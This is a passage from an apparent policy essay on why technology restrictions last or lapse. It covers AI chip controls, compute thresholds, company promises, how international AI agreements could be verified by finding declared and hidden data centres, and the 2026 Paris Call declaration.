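Patashnik and Weaver (2020) complain in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* that analysts usually ask whether a policy can pass and rarely whether it will survive. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Eric Patashnik said that policies last longer when they create supporters, weaken or divide opponents, and lead people to make investments that are hard to reverse. Medicare, the American health programme, created supporters. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Johnson was confident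 that older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits.

A security restriction rarely creates supporters like that, because the people it protects don't know that it protected them. Loosening a restriction creates supporters quickly, as it did when companies built strong encryption into their products after 2000 and customers came to depend on it. That helps explain why nobody backed Senator Gregg's attempt to restore the controls. The restriction on CFCs was a rare exception, because it led manufacturers to invest in substitutes.

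Patashnik also cites research finding that a new government programme has a 4% to 5% chance of being altered or ended in each of its first ten years, or 34% to 40% over the whole decade. Programmes that survive about ten years are much safer. These figures describe spending programmes rather than export controls or AI laws, so they are only suggestive, but almost every AI restriction is still in its first few years.

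A policy is more vulnerable in its early years when its benefits are delayed. Patashnik thinks the Affordable Care Act of 2010 struggled at first partly because its costs were visible immediately, while some of its main benefits took three or four years to arrive. The EU's high-risk duties had the same weakness.

Opponents can defeat a restriction without repealing it. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes what Patashnik calls smothering, in which a reform formally remains in place while later policies undermine its purpose. Something similar happened to the 2017 review panel for pathogen research, which continued to exist but reviewed few experiments. Kelman reports that reforms last best when they change institutions. A regulator with its own staff and budget would give an AI rule at least one organised defender.

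The Nuclear Suppliers Group is hard to fit into this account because it has lasted half a century with voluntary rules and without mass voter support. Organised supporters evidently help restrictions last, but a few governments with a strong interest of their own in keeping the restrictions can take their place.

### Durable is not the same as good

It was right to end the control on etching machines and most of the satellite rules for friendly countries. A designer who aimed only at durability would have kept both. It is better to make a restriction hard to remove while it still keeps technology from the target, and easy to remove after that.

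With the break-even model's invented numbers, the ban is worth 42 a year when the target can find 20% of its supply elsewhere, and −28 when it can find 70%. Delaying the ban's removal by a year therefore gains 42 in the first case and loses 28 in the second. If officials can't tell the two cases apart, slowing every proposed loosening has a net benefit only if more than 40% of the proposals are mistaken. Better estimates of foreign supply would let them slow only the mistaken ones.

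### Where AI restrictions are weakest

The greatest weakness of **chip controls** is that one president can reverse them alone. They also stop working once the chips are sold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls assume someone can confirm how a buyer uses the chips, notice when they move to a third country, and prevent the same buyer from renting computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that if exporters could verify how foreign customers used their chips, the United States could replace some sweeping bans with conditional sales. That would lower the cost to exporters and give them less reason to lobby.

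The weakest part of **compute-based duties** is what they measure. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 operations and review it regularly. Regular review is sensible, but Kaplan's figures suggest that 10^26 is already too high. Regulators also depend on developers to report their own totals, and Ansari finds no independent technical way to check them in the EU, the United States or Britain.

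**Company promises** are weakest because each company judges whether it has kept its own promise. Companies also know little about one another's safeguards, which further weakens promises that depend on what competitors do. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a partial remedy called confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that lets a program run on private data without exposing it. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have used it in a trial in which each side could inspect the code but not the other's secrets. Wider use could correct honest mistakes about rivals, but it wouldn't help if a company simply wanted to loosen its promise.

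**An agreement between states** could solve the problem of outside suppliers, provided both the United States and China joined. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that legislators in both countries appeared to be retreating from stricter AI rules to avoid falling behind the other. An agreement is meant to remove that pressure, but its weakest point is checking compliance.

### Checking computers that a country declares

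According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm both that a country is using its declared computers as it says and that it has no undeclared ones.

Six methods of monitoring declared computers could each work independently. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but their success depends on the loyalty of those involved. Until researchers have done much more work on the technical methods, a determined state could probably get round them.

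Inspectors who learn too much are as serious a problem here as in older arms control, because an AI data centre may hold military secrets as well as trade secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a design that limits what the inspectors see:

1. While a country's computers run, special hardware records a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
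2. The country later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and guard together.
3. A program there confirms that the data match the code, and tests whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in weapons. Harack also warned that confidential computing built for commercial use might not withstand an attack by a great power.

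*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves an AI cluster at its link to the outside world, instead of monitoring each chip. The record would give inspectors raw evidence, but they would still need other methods to decide whether the work was allowed.

A cruder alternative is physical access, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* can often substitute for missing verification technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. But governments would have to accept the kind of intrusion that has made other agreements fail, so they probably wouldn't agree without a serious scare first.

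Waiting for better hardware is also risky, because chip production may become less concentrated and harder to track in the meantime. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own use and another four years to spread them widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

### Finding computers that a country hides

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a secret data centre, measured in H100-equivalents, would have to be for outsiders to miss it. The table combines its findings with a rough calculation of how long each site would take to complete training runs of three sizes if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

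| Chips (H100-equivalents) | What outsiders might notice | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, unusual for so small a building | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | Little, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |

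Satellites can usually find sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. The evidence for this cutoff is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one study, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Spy agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a government that tried to conceal a site might be able to hide one with more than 10,000 chips.

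Proposed agreements would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A site near the smallest detectable size could exceed the lowest limit in three days but would need about eight years to exceed the highest. However, better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes a 10,000-chip site ten months today will take it seven weeks a year from now. Several small sites might also train one model together. An agreement would therefore be easiest to police now, while the most dangerous models still need large sites.

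Tracking the chips is more promising than searching for buildings. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, the memory inside them or the machines that print them, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory. Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known corporate owner. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced, still enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

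The analysis covers only what is technically possible. It omits how the US and Chinese governments would check each other's enforcement and what either would do after catching a violation.

### The Paris Call

The most recent international text avoids most of these difficulties because its signatories agree to much less. On November 9, 2026, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The US Treasury secretary took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration stayed open to others, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including those of Britain and Japan.

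The signatories promise to develop common ways of testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training, and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The Paris Call declaration sets no common risk limits, so companies have no shared level of danger at which they must stop. It leaves safety standards to national authorities, so a developer's duties still depend on where it operates. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. Published versions also differ on compliance checks. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)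 omits the word from the same sentence.

The Paris Call may well last, since it places little burden on its members and nobody has much reason to lobby against it. Barrett's warning about treaties that require nothing applies here. Its practical value probably lies more in the shared tests and incident categories, because a stricter agreement would need both in order to define a violation.
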